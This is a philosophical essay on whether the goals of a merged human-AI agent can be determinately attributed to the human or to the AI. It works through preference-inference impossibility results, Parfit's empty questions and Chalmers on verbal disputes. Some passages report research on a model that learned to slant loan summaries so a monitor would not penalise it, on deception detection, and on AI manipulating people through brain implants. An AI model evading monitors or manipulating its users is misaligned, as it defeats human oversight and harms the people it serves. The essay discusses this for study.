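# Whether goal indeterminacy dissolves or sharpens the question of who governs a merged human-AI agent

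## Merging with AI, composite agents and what governing means

Merging with AI is the idea that a person and an artificial intelligence could join so closely that they think and act as one. People in Silicon Valley call it "the Merge", which *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of a man with a brain implant, describes as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Most of them expect to use a brain-computer interface, which records brain activity and sends it to a computer, where it might move a cursor or a robotic arm. Some interfaces only read the brain, while others also write to it by changing what the neurons do. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a post on what such devices could do for AI safety, says a merge would need both reading and writing.

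If a pair like this acts as a single agent, does that agent serve the person's goals or the AI system's? On some accounts of what goals are, several answers could fit equally well, and no further fact would determine which is correct. It is not obvious whether that should reassure anyone.

### Merging as an answer to AI risk

Elon Musk founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. In an interview that year, he presented merging with AI as a solution to the control problem, which is how to keep very capable AI systems under human direction. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* reproduces the passage. Musk argued that we each already have a digital extension of ourselves, and that the only trouble is the slow link to it. A faster link would make a person an "AI-human symbiote". If anyone who wanted this could have it, he argued, there would be no separate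 AI dictator to fear, "because we are the AI collectively".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He has written about a merge since 2017, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Aims to Rival Neuralink with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), a summary of a report in The Verge. In his essay "The merge", he argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team whose members care about each other. In his view, merging would not require electrodes, and becoming close friends with a chatbot would count as a form of it.

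Both arguments assume an answer to the question about goals. If the AI half of Musk's symbiote sets the merged agent's aims, the control problem remains, now inside that agent. Altman's team needs members who care about one another's wellbeing, and a fast connection alone does not make them care.

The companies are a long way from anything like this. Neuralink put its first implant into a person, Noland Arbaugh, on 28 January 2024. Its fine electrode threads sit in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, and he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to launch LINK, a trial open to some people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells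 behind voluntary movement. By then, the company had counted more than 30 participants. A pivotal trial can support a later application to sell a device, but the implant remains investigational (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). In Barrow Neurological Institute's *PRIME Study Site Announcement*, Neuralink says it aims to address unmet medical needs first and to "unlock human potential" in the long term.

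Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, has the more ambitious name but the less developed technology. OpenAI announced in January that it was joining the lab's first funding round (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026), which raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders said they plan to detect neural activity with ultrasound and add proteins to the brain to strengthen the signal. Most of this technology is not yet ready for use in a medical device, and one founder, Alex Blania, expects it to take many years. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026)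 reported that by October the lab had still not announced which uses it would offer, and that only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in trials.

So nobody has merged with an AI system in Musk's sense. Arbaugh has a device that reads his intended movements and software that turns them into commands, though Vance describes him as having AI fused into his brain. BCI SONICS (2026), a company in Shanghai, has proposed going further with a "Read–AI–Write" loop, in which software would interpret a person's brain signals, adjust the ultrasound that stimulates the brain and then monitor the response. The company's intended medical uses, beginning with a kind of chronic pain, are all at the research stage.

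### What would merge with what

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav makes the most careful attempt to list the possibilities, asking what the human would contribute to the AI system.

One candidate is values. The AI system shows the person a set of possible outcomes, the interface detects how desirable she finds each one, and the system searches for the actions most likely to bring about the outcome she rated highest. Plugging in the part of the brain that stores a person's values would be simpler, but niplav doubts that such a part exists. People do not seem to clearly separate what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else.

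The person could instead contribute cognition. Engineers would work out which part of an AI system is most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and give that job to a human with an interface, leaving short-term planning to the machine. Or she could contribute policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. She could overwrite what the AI system was about to do, or the system could draw its policy directly from her brain. niplav assumes AI systems that maximise some objective, and sees an obvious danger in this arrangement, because a system with a different objective from hers does better if she loses the power to interfere.

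Influence can also run from the AI system into the brain. With write access to the brain, a hostile system might take over the person. niplav thinks the brain has few defences against this, since humans evolved among other humans who manipulated them through speech, never directly through their neurons. Restricting the interface to reading would block this route but still leave room for manipulation, because a person who inspects the system's inner workings sees what the system displays to her.

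niplav reviews the options and concludes that "merging" is underspecified, that no one has published an account of what it would be or why it would make AI safe, and that most proposals mainly offer faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI system feedback or study its behaviour. An interface might let her do this twice as fast, but the advantage disappears once the AI system is also twice as fast. This is a good objection to merging as a safety plan, and Merge Labs' founders did not answer it when they spoke to Core Memory. They talked about bandwidth and reaching more of the brain, but not about how a disagreement between the person and the machine would be resolved.

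That objection is weaker against asking who governs, because if merging is mostly fast interaction, an ordinary person with an ordinary chatbot may already be partly merged. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual map of natural and artificial minds, treats human-AI pairs as "composite cognitive entities" and sorts them by how tightly they are bound. A robot vacuum cleaner is an instrument, and its owner makes the decisions. A language model used as a collaborator has a wide repertoire of its own, so the partnership lasts only while its goals and the user's overlap. In what the paper calls integrated hybrids, perception and decision-making are spread across both parts. It puts tightly coupled users of language models in this class, alongside future brain interfaces. In some integrated hybrids the human can still monitor and correct the whole, but in others that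 control has weakened and errors compound, as when an isolated person grows over-attached to a chatbot that keeps encouraging him.

### Composite agents and coupling rules

A *composite agent* is a human and an AI system coupled so closely that an observer can describe their joint behaviour as that of one agent. The human and the AI system are its *components*. The *coupling rule* is whatever turns the components' signals or preferences into one action. It might be a few lines of software or a habit, such as accepting every suggestion.

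*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) illustrates a coupling rule, though it doesn't use the term. Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain recordings into text, and she imagines a morning at work there in 2027. She wears a band around her head and looks over some plots that an AI agent has made. The labels confuse her and the prose irritates her. A model turns these vague reactions into written instructions, partly by predicting the kind of thing she would say, and the instructions go to the agent every ten seconds without her pressing anything. Later, while making coffee, she briefly recalls what she wants to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day, and the agent starts work on an updated plot that she might want to show.

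It is unclear whether she wanted the plot. She had not asked for it, but she might well have been pleased to get it. The coupling rule here includes the model's guesses about her, the automatic sending, and whatever the agent adds, so it is hard to separate her wishes from the software's contribution.

Small details of a rule can change who decides. Suppose a rule has the software carry out the person's decoded instruction whenever it rates its reading as at least 90% likely to be right, and otherwise carry out the AI system's best guess about what to do. If the signals are clear one day and noisy the next, all the decisions pass from the person to the AI system, and an onlooker may not notice any change. OpenAI expects interfaces to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals, so designers will face such choices even when they only mean to help.

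### What it is to have a goal

We need some idea of what a goal is before we can say whose goals a composite serves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives an influential account in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume the thing will do what its maker designed it to do, as anyone does when predicting when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

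A *goal ascription* is a statement that a system has certain goals, made to explain or predict what it does. Goal ascriptions can make prediction easier. Suppose a chess computer could take your knight, but would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. Tracing the currents through its chips would take far too long, and most players could not follow its program either. But if you assume that it wants to keep its rook and knows about the trap, you can predict at once that it will leave the knight alone.

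For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is simply to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity, so attributing them to such a system is not pretending. We choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective matter. He also sees that the test must not be too easy to pass. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is would predict its behaviour correctly, but would tell us nothing new about it.

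On this account, two goal ascriptions can both fit in two different ways. The first is *underdetermination*, where the evidence so far fits both ascriptions but further facts could settle which is right. For example, every game the chess computer has played so far might fit both "it wants to win" and "it wants to keep its pieces". We could then test it with a position in which it can win only by sacrificing its queen.

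Now suppose you know everything about the program, including the move it would make in every possible position. It sacrifices pieces in about half of the positions where that would win, with no pattern. You could say that it wants to win and often misses sacrifices, or that it wants to keep its pieces and often miscounts them. If both descriptions predict its play equally well, and no better one exists, this is a case of *indeterminacy*, meaning that several goal ascriptions remain acceptable even when all the facts are known.

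Dennett accepts that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe and want, and two rival interpretations of a person may be about equally good. He calls the radical version of the problem "practically negligible" for human beings, because few interpretations work for a system with many rich connections to the world. However, he was writing about people, animals and single machines, so applying his view to composites extends it, and his reassurance may not hold for them. A composite also has many connections to the world, but its two components can want different things, and in that respect it looks rather like a person with contradictory beliefs.

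### Three senses of "governs"

The word "governs" is also ambiguous. Saying that the human's goals govern a composite may mean that those goals best predict what the composite does (the predictive sense), or that the human wins when the components disagree (the conflict sense). It may also mean that the human has the rightful authority over what the composite does, whoever in fact gets their way.

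Different parties can govern in different senses. Suppose a woman's AI component plans her days. She can cancel any plan with a thought, but she stopped checking the plans long ago and never cancels one. The AI component's preferences predict nearly everything the pair does, so it governs in the predictive sense. She governs in the conflict sense, because she would prevail if she objected. Whether she ought to have the last word is a moral and perhaps legal question that a complete record of what the pair does and would do could not settle. The dispute over indeterminate goals is therefore mainly about the predictive and conflict senses.

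There are two possible views of that dispute, and both apply to composites the arguments that philosophers and AI researchers first made about people or single AI systems. On the *deflationary view*, "whose goals govern?" has no answer beyond the facts about what the composite would do in particular situations, such as when its components disagree, so people should ask about those situations instead. On the *risk view*, indeterminate goals are themselves a safety problem, because they leave open what the composite will do in situations unlike those in which it was trained, tested or observed. Years of good behaviour in familiar situations would then give little assurance about its behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

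## Why several goal ascriptions fit the same composite

Both views assume that more than one goal ascription can fit the same composite. This assumption needs some argument, because in daily life we usually recognize one another's goals without much trouble.

When we infer someone's goals, we combine what he did with an assumption about how well his actions serve his aims. Suppose a man on a diet eats a slice of cake at a party. If we assume that he does what he most wants to do, he wanted the cake more than he wanted to lose weight. If we assume that he is weak-willed, he may have wanted to lose weight more and given in. His behavior is the same either way, so our assumption about his rationality decides which goal we ascribe to him. Watching him for longer would help a little, since he might hide the plate or look glum afterwards, but we would need another assumption to treat either as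 evidence of what he wanted.

### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how severe this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and tries to infer her *reward function*, a rule that scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. Her *policy* is the full list of what she would do in every situation. Her *planner* is whatever turns her reward function into her policy, including her biases and forgetfulness. A planner p and a reward function R fit a policy π if the planner produces exactly that policy when given that reward function, or p(R) = π. Each pair that fits consists of a goal ascription, R, and an explicit assumption about her rationality, p.

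Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that already has a person's whole policy, so it can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more by watching her. Every reward function still fits her behavior, because any of them can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces her actual policy. Her behavior is therefore compatible with any goal, as long as we assume no limit on how badly she pursues it.

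The paper's main result is that the machine cannot rule out such a planner by preferring the simplest explanation. The paper measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair could be. In the first, she wants nothing, and her planner happens to produce her policy. In the second, she wants only to do what she in fact does in each situation, and she always succeeds. In the third, she wants above all to avoid doing what she does, and she always fails.

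These pairs of a goal and a planner are simple because a few extra lines of code can build each of them from the policy, and any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. Sensible ascriptions have similarly simple alternatives. Suppose a mother wants her children to be well and is fairly good at looking after them. Reversing both parts gives a mother who wants them to be ill and whose planner reliably pursues the opposite of what she wants. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, and the reversed one adds little more than a couple of minus signs.

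One step in the argument is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible pair is more complex than an absurd one, and they need this to conclude that simplicity favours the absurd pair. A sensible pair has to record exactly how the person is biased, including why an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational. So a sensible pair contains a lot of information, but so does a person's policy. If her brain really does work by wanting things and planning for them, the sensible pair might be close to the shortest way of generating that policy. Even then, simplicity would not rule out the reversed pair, which is about as short as the sensible one.

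People still often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and think we could not have learned them from observing behaviour alone.

If we only want to predict someone's actions, it does not matter which pair we choose, since they all make the same predictions. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts prediction, which was Dennett's purpose, with working out what people want in order to give it to them. A machine with the second purpose can do very badly if it chooses the wrong pair. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out. People who ask whose goals a composite serves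 usually want to know whether the person is getting what she wants, so they also need more than good predictions.

### What a composite adds

Armstrong and Mindermann considered a single person, so applying their result to a composite is an extension. The indeterminacy is worse for a composite, because an observer who sees only the pair's joint behaviour has to recover two reward functions, two planners and a coupling rule from one policy.

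Suppose a woman's AI component manages her evenings, and the pair works until midnight most nights. Perhaps she is ambitious and the AI component helps her, in which case her goals govern. Perhaps she would rather rest, but the AI component values her output and the coupling rule favours the AI component, in which case its goals govern. Or perhaps both components would prefer her to rest, but the rule repeatedly and wrongly treats her restlessness as a request for more work. The one-line proof also applies here, because whatever the two components want, some coupling rule ignores them both and produces the pair's behaviour.

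An observer of a real device would have more evidence, because engineers can read the rule's code and record what each component sends to it. But they may not be able to explain each component on its own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes two mice in a maze that can both smell the same cheese and must move at the same time. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If one turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. The standard methods for analyzing such cases assume at the start that the mice cooperate or that they compete, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A person and an AI component that keep adapting to each other would present the same difficulty, and whether they cooperate or compete is part of what we want to find out.

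An AI component that can write to the brain adds a further problem. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann model machines that override human preferences, by methods ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. In their model, the person follows her usual policy unless the machine turns on a switch, which makes her act to maximise a reward function that the machine has chosen.

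Suppose a woman who has always refused night shifts begins to accept them once her implant starts stimulating her brain. We can say that she is rational throughout and her goals changed when the stimulation began, or that her goals stayed the same and the implant hijacked her planner. Her behaviour fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides a person when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores poorly on her own reward function, but to apply this we must already know which reward function is hers. They also acknowledge that, since nobody is perfectly rational, their definition counts a machine as overriding her even if it simply leaves her as she is.

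### How much weight each component has

Suppose we solved all these problems and knew what each component prefers, how strongly, and the general form of the coupling rule. The only remaining question would be how much say each component has, and the answer would still be partly indeterminate.

Let ΔH be the strength of the human's preference for option A over option B, with a negative number if she prefers B, and let ΔM be the same for the AI component. The human's weight, w, is a number between 0 and 1. The composite chooses A when

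w·ΔH + (1−w)·ΔM > 0

and chooses B when the sum is negative. If both components prefer A, the sum is positive whatever w is, so we could watch them agree for years and learn nothing about their weights. We need conflict cases.

In conflict case 1, the human prefers A with strength 4 and the AI component prefers B with strength 1 (ΔH = +4, ΔM = −1). The composite chooses A, so 4w − (1−w) is positive and w is more than 0.2. In conflict case 2, the human slightly prefers A and the AI component strongly prefers B (ΔH = +1, ΔM = −4). The composite chooses B, so w − 4(1−w) is negative and w is less than 0.8.

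We cannot yet tell which component has more weight, but another conflict could help. If ΔH were +2 and ΔM were −2, the composite would choose A only if w was above 0.5. With enough well-chosen conflicts, we could narrow w down as far as we liked, so this part of the example is a case of underdetermination.

Measuring the AI component's preferences in units four times finer makes every ΔM four times larger, just as a table's length is a larger number in centimetres than in metres. The preferences themselves are unchanged. But conflict case 1 now requires 4w − 4(1−w) to be positive, so w is above 0.5, and conflict case 2 requires w − 16(1−w) to be negative, so w is below about 0.94. The human now has more weight than the AI component. With units four times coarser than the original, the AI component has more weight than the human.

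| Units for the AI component's preferences | ΔM in conflict case 1 | ΔM in conflict case 2 | Human's weight, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −4 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Four times finer | −4 | −16 | between 0.5 and about 0.94 |
| Four times coarser | −0.25 | −1 | between about 0.06 and 0.5 |

The composite chooses A in conflict case 1 and B in conflict case 2 on every row, and observing more conflicts would not help us choose between the rows. Suppose we had observed enough to put w at exactly 0.4 in the original units, which seems to give the AI component more weight. In the finer units, the same rule has a w of about 0.73 and makes the same choice in every possible case. (Making the AI component's units k times finer multiplies w/(1−w) by k.) So although the composite's choice in each case is determinate, its choices do not determine whether the human has more weight than the AI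 component.

Rescaling a single agent's rewards is harmless. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, if we double all of one person's rewards, her preferences stay in the same order. The problem arises when we rescale one component's rewards but not the other's.

Two natural ways of choosing a common unit for the components' preferences have problems. We could measure how many minutes each component would wait to get its way, but an AI component that doesn't mind waiting would then seem to have enormously strong preferences about everything. Or we could set each component's strongest preference to the same number. In the example, both strongest preferences are 4, so this gives the original units. But suppose the pair then meets a situation in which both prefer the same option and the AI component's preference has a strength of 16. We learn nothing about the coupling rule, because they agree, yet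 under this convention we would now have to divide all the AI component's numbers by four, which gives the bottom row of the table. Economists have the same difficulty when they try to compare how much two people would benefit from something.

Some facts about the weights are the same in any units. If the composite ignores the human however strongly she feels, w is 0 in all of them. If w falls from 0.4 to 0.3 over a year, it also falls in any other units, provided that we use the same ones at both times. It can therefore be a fact that the AI component is gaining influence, even though whether it has more influence than the human depends on the units.

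### Stricter definitions of a goal

A stricter definition of a goal might allow only one ascription. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes such a definition. Dennett's test is whether treating a system as an agent improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo instead assume we already know how the system works inside, and ask whether we can consistently interpret its inner states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions.

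An *interpretation map* matches each of a system's inner states with a set of probabilities about some hidden feature of the world. When an input moves the system from one inner state to another, those probabilities must change according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence. The interpretation also supplies a reward function, and the system must always take the best action given its beliefs and those rewards. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to act without seeing the whole situation.) In one worked example, the machine's inner state is a number between 0 and 1. If we read that number as the machine's confidence that a hidden variable has a particular value, it updates correctly with each input, and the machine switches from one action to the other at 0.1188, exactly where the best action changes.

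These conditions are so demanding that no person would meet them, since people do not follow Bayes' theorem exactly. Biehl and Virgo chose them for their precision and do not claim that they are realistic. Even this definition does not yield a unique goal. The rewards belong to the interpretation, and the machine never observes them. If we double every reward, the same actions are still best. The beliefs do not have to be correct, as long as they are consistent with one another. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation, so if we applied this literally to a composite with two consistent interpretations, we would count two agents.

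In the proof, some inputs are impossible according to the interpretation, and if one arrives anyway, the system may do anything without contradicting the interpretation. This matters for the risk view because "this composite serves her goals" could be a flawless interpretation and still not limit what the composite does when it receives an input that the interpretation ruled out.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about detecting goals. Among other things, they criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores how directed a system is towards a goal by how well we can predict its behaviour if we assume it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese scores highly for wanting cheese, but this behaviour doesn't show whether it wants that piece or any piece, or whether it would settle for cheese tomorrow. We could test the first question by swapping the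 cheese, but we can always create a new rival goal by adding another condition to the description. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such scores only measure how well a system fits a particular model of it.

That conclusion is stronger than the examples support. How well a model fits a mouse is an objective matter, and swapping the cheese would rule out some goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures can be useful in practice. Their examples do show that the observer has to supply the list of candidate goals. The observer of a composite must decide whether "her goals" means what she wants tonight or what she would want after thinking it over, and a composite could serve one of these and not the other.

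### When the AI component is a language model

The AI component will often be a language model, which makes its side of the comparison especially difficult. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines whether it is possible to test a tool that detects when an AI system is deceiving people. Such a test would require examples of systems that were definitely deceiving someone, and therefore some way to know what those systems believed and wanted.

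We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can usually guess their desires and infer their beliefs from their actions. We don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its beliefs are unstable because it readily responds to a description of a situation by playing a part in it. We are left with only its actions, and if the model does nothing but converse, those are also its statements, so we cannot compare what it says with what it does.

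Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor, or it could be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. Smith and colleagues lean towards a reflex because the training was narrow.

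They were discussing AI systems on their own. With a composite, we recover some of the missing information, because we know a good deal about what people want. But if the model adopts whatever role the conversation suggests, and the person supplies most of the conversation, then some of the preferences we attribute to the AI component may be the person's own. ΔM would then depend partly on ΔH, although the weighting formula treats them as separate.

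Not every leftover ambiguity matters. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at the office and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or on some flat surface, but nobody needs one to understand him. Smith and colleagues think it is possible in principle to identify strategic deception in AI systems, despite the difficulties.

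### Would looking inside help?

The evidence so far has mostly been behavioural. A composite also has internal workings, and we can examine at least those of its artificial part.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how reading an agent's code can help identify its goal. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and judge from his manner that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but her call fits both. Now suppose Alice is a program whose code we can read. If the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want money. If it estimates the chance from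 Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win.

Looking inside should help even more with a coupling rule, which engineers may have written themselves. An outsider might need months of observation to discover a rule like the 90% threshold in the earlier example, but an engineer could find it in the code in minutes. The components may also leave readable evidence. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception known in language models in 2025 still relied on reasoning that the models wrote out before answering, although they expect later models might not need to write it down.

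However, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, we can learn what Alice wants from the code only if its variables mean what their names suggest. Someone could rename them all, and a human brain has no such names. niplav also doubts that the brain has a separate part for values, so there may be no part of the person that we could label "preferences" and compare with a part of the machine.

A system may also have a goal that none of its parts represents. A chess program may often make discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to reveal a threat from another, and its opponent can plan for this. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one emerges from its search for good moves. Smith and colleagues use this example to show that a detector trained on a system's internals could miss a real pattern in its behavior. Similarly, a composite might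 reliably protect the person's long-term plans even though neither component nor the rule contains that aim.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. When there were enough networks for a reliable result, the classifier did no better than chance. They take this to mean that many different arrangements of weights can implement the same goal, so most goals leave no recognisable trace. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the networks only sorted data points and did not pursue anything, and running each of them on data from both tasks would probably have told the two groups apart. The experiment does show that complete access to a system's internals does not guarantee that anyone can interpret them.

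Looking inside the composite could reveal the coupling rule. It could also rule out most of the absurd planners, provided we first agree on some signs of a preference, such as changing more slowly than beliefs do. Those signs are again normative assumptions, but most people would accept them.

Inspecting the composite's software would not show how to compare the strength of the human's preferences with that of the AI component's. Suppose an engineer finds that the software multiplies the human's signal by 0.4 and the AI component's by 0.6. She could make the AI component report its preferences in finer units and change the two numbers to about 0.73 and 0.27, and the composite would behave exactly as before. She might do better if both signals reached a single switch as voltages, because she could then compare them in volts. But she would learn only how strongly each component affects the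 switch. A person with a strong preference but a faint signal would affect it less than an AI component with a weak preference and a strong signal.

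## The argument that the question of who governs is empty

An engineer could have every recording of a composite and every line of its code and still be unable to say whether the human or the AI component has more weight. On the deflationary view, this is because there is no further fact to find.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example of a question like this. A club holds meetings for several years and then stops. Some years later, a few of its members form a club with the same name and the same rules. Have they revived the old club, or started a new one that is exactly like it? A rule in the old club about how to revive it would settle the question. But suppose there was no such rule, no law applies, and the members themselves wouldn't know what to say. Then "this is the same club" is neither true nor false. Yet nobody is missing any information, because a club's existence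 just involves people meeting in certain ways, and we know who met, when, and under what rules.

Parfit calls a question *empty* when we can know everything about what happened without answering it. We could still decide to call the new club the old one, but we would only be choosing between two descriptions of the same events.

The deflationary argument applies this idea to composites:

1. A composite's goals are patterns in what it does and would do.
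2. For some composites, "the human's goals govern" and "the AI component's goals govern" capture the pattern equally well.
3. Once we have listed what such a composite would do in every situation, choosing between the two ascriptions adds no information about it.
4. A question is empty if we can know everything there is to know without answering it.
5. So for these composites, the question of whose goals govern is empty.

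Parfit himself was writing about clubs, nations and people, and not about composites.

A question is empty if, once we know the other facts, its answer would tell us only what to call them. Empty questions often have no answer, but some do. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines an operation that replaces some of his cells with exact duplicates. If it replaces none, he is the person who wakes up, and if it replaces all of them, many people would say that person is a copy. For some operations in between, "will that person be me?" has no answer. The question is also empty, since we could know exactly which cells the surgeons would replace and what the resulting person would be like. An empty question that does have an answer is whether several trees we know to be growing together on a hill make up a copse. They do, but in learning this we learn only what to call them.

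### Banning the word

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, gives a test for whether two people disagree about the world or only about words. They stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then try to state what they disagree about. If they still disagree over some sentence, and settling that disagreement would at least partly settle the original one, the dispute was about more than words. If they cannot find such a sentence, it was probably verbal. In *Moby Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. Without the word "fish", he and a biologist might have nothing left to argue about.

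We can try this on a merged agent. Suppose a woman has an implant whose AI component manages her savings with her. She is cautious, and the AI component prefers investments that grow quickly. Two engineers, Ana and Ben, study the pair. Ana thinks the woman governs and Ben thinks the AI component does. We forbid them to use "govern", "goal", "serve" or "in charge", and ask what they disagree about.

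Ben might say that a purchase would go through even if the woman tried to stop it, and Ana might deny this. They would then disagree about a matter of fact, which they could settle by asking her to try to stop one.

Or they might agree that the woman could stop any purchase but hasn't stopped one for two years, during which the AI component's preferences predicted nearly everything the pair bought. In that case, Ana was using "governs" in the conflict sense and Ben in the predictive sense. Chalmers suggests replacing a word like this with two new ones. If the woman governs₁ and the AI component governs₂, Ana and Ben can accept both statements. Ana may still insist that governing₁ is real governing, but it is hard to see what difference this would make unless they care how other people use the word. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes the usual advice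 for merely verbal disputes, which is to declare them over.

They might also both use "weight" in the conflict sense and agree about what the pair would do in every possible conflict, but still disagree about which component has more weight because they measure the AI component's preferences in different units. Once we ban the word "weight", the only sentence they might still disagree about is "she wants it more than the AI component does". If wanting something more just means having more effect on the choice, that sentence is another way of saying she has more weight, and their dispute is verbal.

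However, Ana may mean that the woman *feels* more strongly about it. Parfit asks us to imagine that we know everything about how an injured insect or alien behaves and how its nerves work, but still wonder whether it is in great pain or feels nothing. He finds it incredible that this could be a question about words. If an AI component could feel anything, there might also be an answer to whether it felt more strongly than the woman, and a list of what the pair would do might not contain that answer. The deflationary argument avoids this problem only because its first premise defines goals in terms of behaviour.

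Chalmers makes a related exception to his own test. He thinks a few concepts, probably including consciousness and the moral "ought", are so basic that we cannot express them in other words. Two people may really disagree about whether mice are conscious even if they cannot restate their disagreement in other words. He notes that Dennett disagrees about consciousness and thinks that once we have settled what a system can do, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty.

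Chalmers also points out that the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. So whether "whose goals govern?" is an empty question depends on who is asking. At most, it is empty for people who already agree about everything the composite would do.

### Goals as causes or as descriptions

The fullest recent defence of the first premise, that goals are patterns in behaviour, is Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which responds to the worry that training might produce AI systems that secretly work against people. Belrose and Pope discuss single AI systems. They reject *goal realism*, the view that a system's goals come first and its behaviour follows from them. People who hold this view often picture an AI system as an engine for achieving goals, with a slot where one goal could be swapped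 for another and the same engine would pursue the new one. Belrose and Pope instead defend *goal reductionism*, the view that the system learns many habits that different contexts set off. People may find it useful to summarise these habits as the pursuit of a goal, but the behaviour comes first.

They argue that even a system with a goal written inside it may not be well described as pursuing that goal. Their example is a program that plans operations for a hospital. It uses a language model to generate some number of possible plans, N, and a classifier trained on past cases to estimate how likely each plan is to end in a malpractice lawsuit. It then picks the plan with the lowest score. If we looked inside, we would probably say that its goal was to avoid lawsuits, but what it does depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to suggest. If N were enormous, the program would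 pick plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a cunning plan to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the management into cancelling all surgery.

The same thing could happen in a composite. In niplav's arrangement for contributing values, the person's reactions to possible outcomes serve as the classifier. An engineer who found those reactions in the software might conclude that the person's goals govern, but the pair's conduct would also depend on which outcomes the AI component showed the person. With enough outcomes to choose from, the pair might select one that happened to produce a strong signal but that the person would regret a minute later.

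Belrose and Pope admit that real systems with inner goals are unlikely to look like their planner, although they think the same forces would be at work. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive AI systems they were criticising, replied in a comment beneath their post that people do have goals that explain what they do. For example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he has that goal in mind when he buys it. He thinks reductionism may miss this. If a composite's AI component worked out its plans from a written aim in the same way, we would have good reason to say the aim came first.

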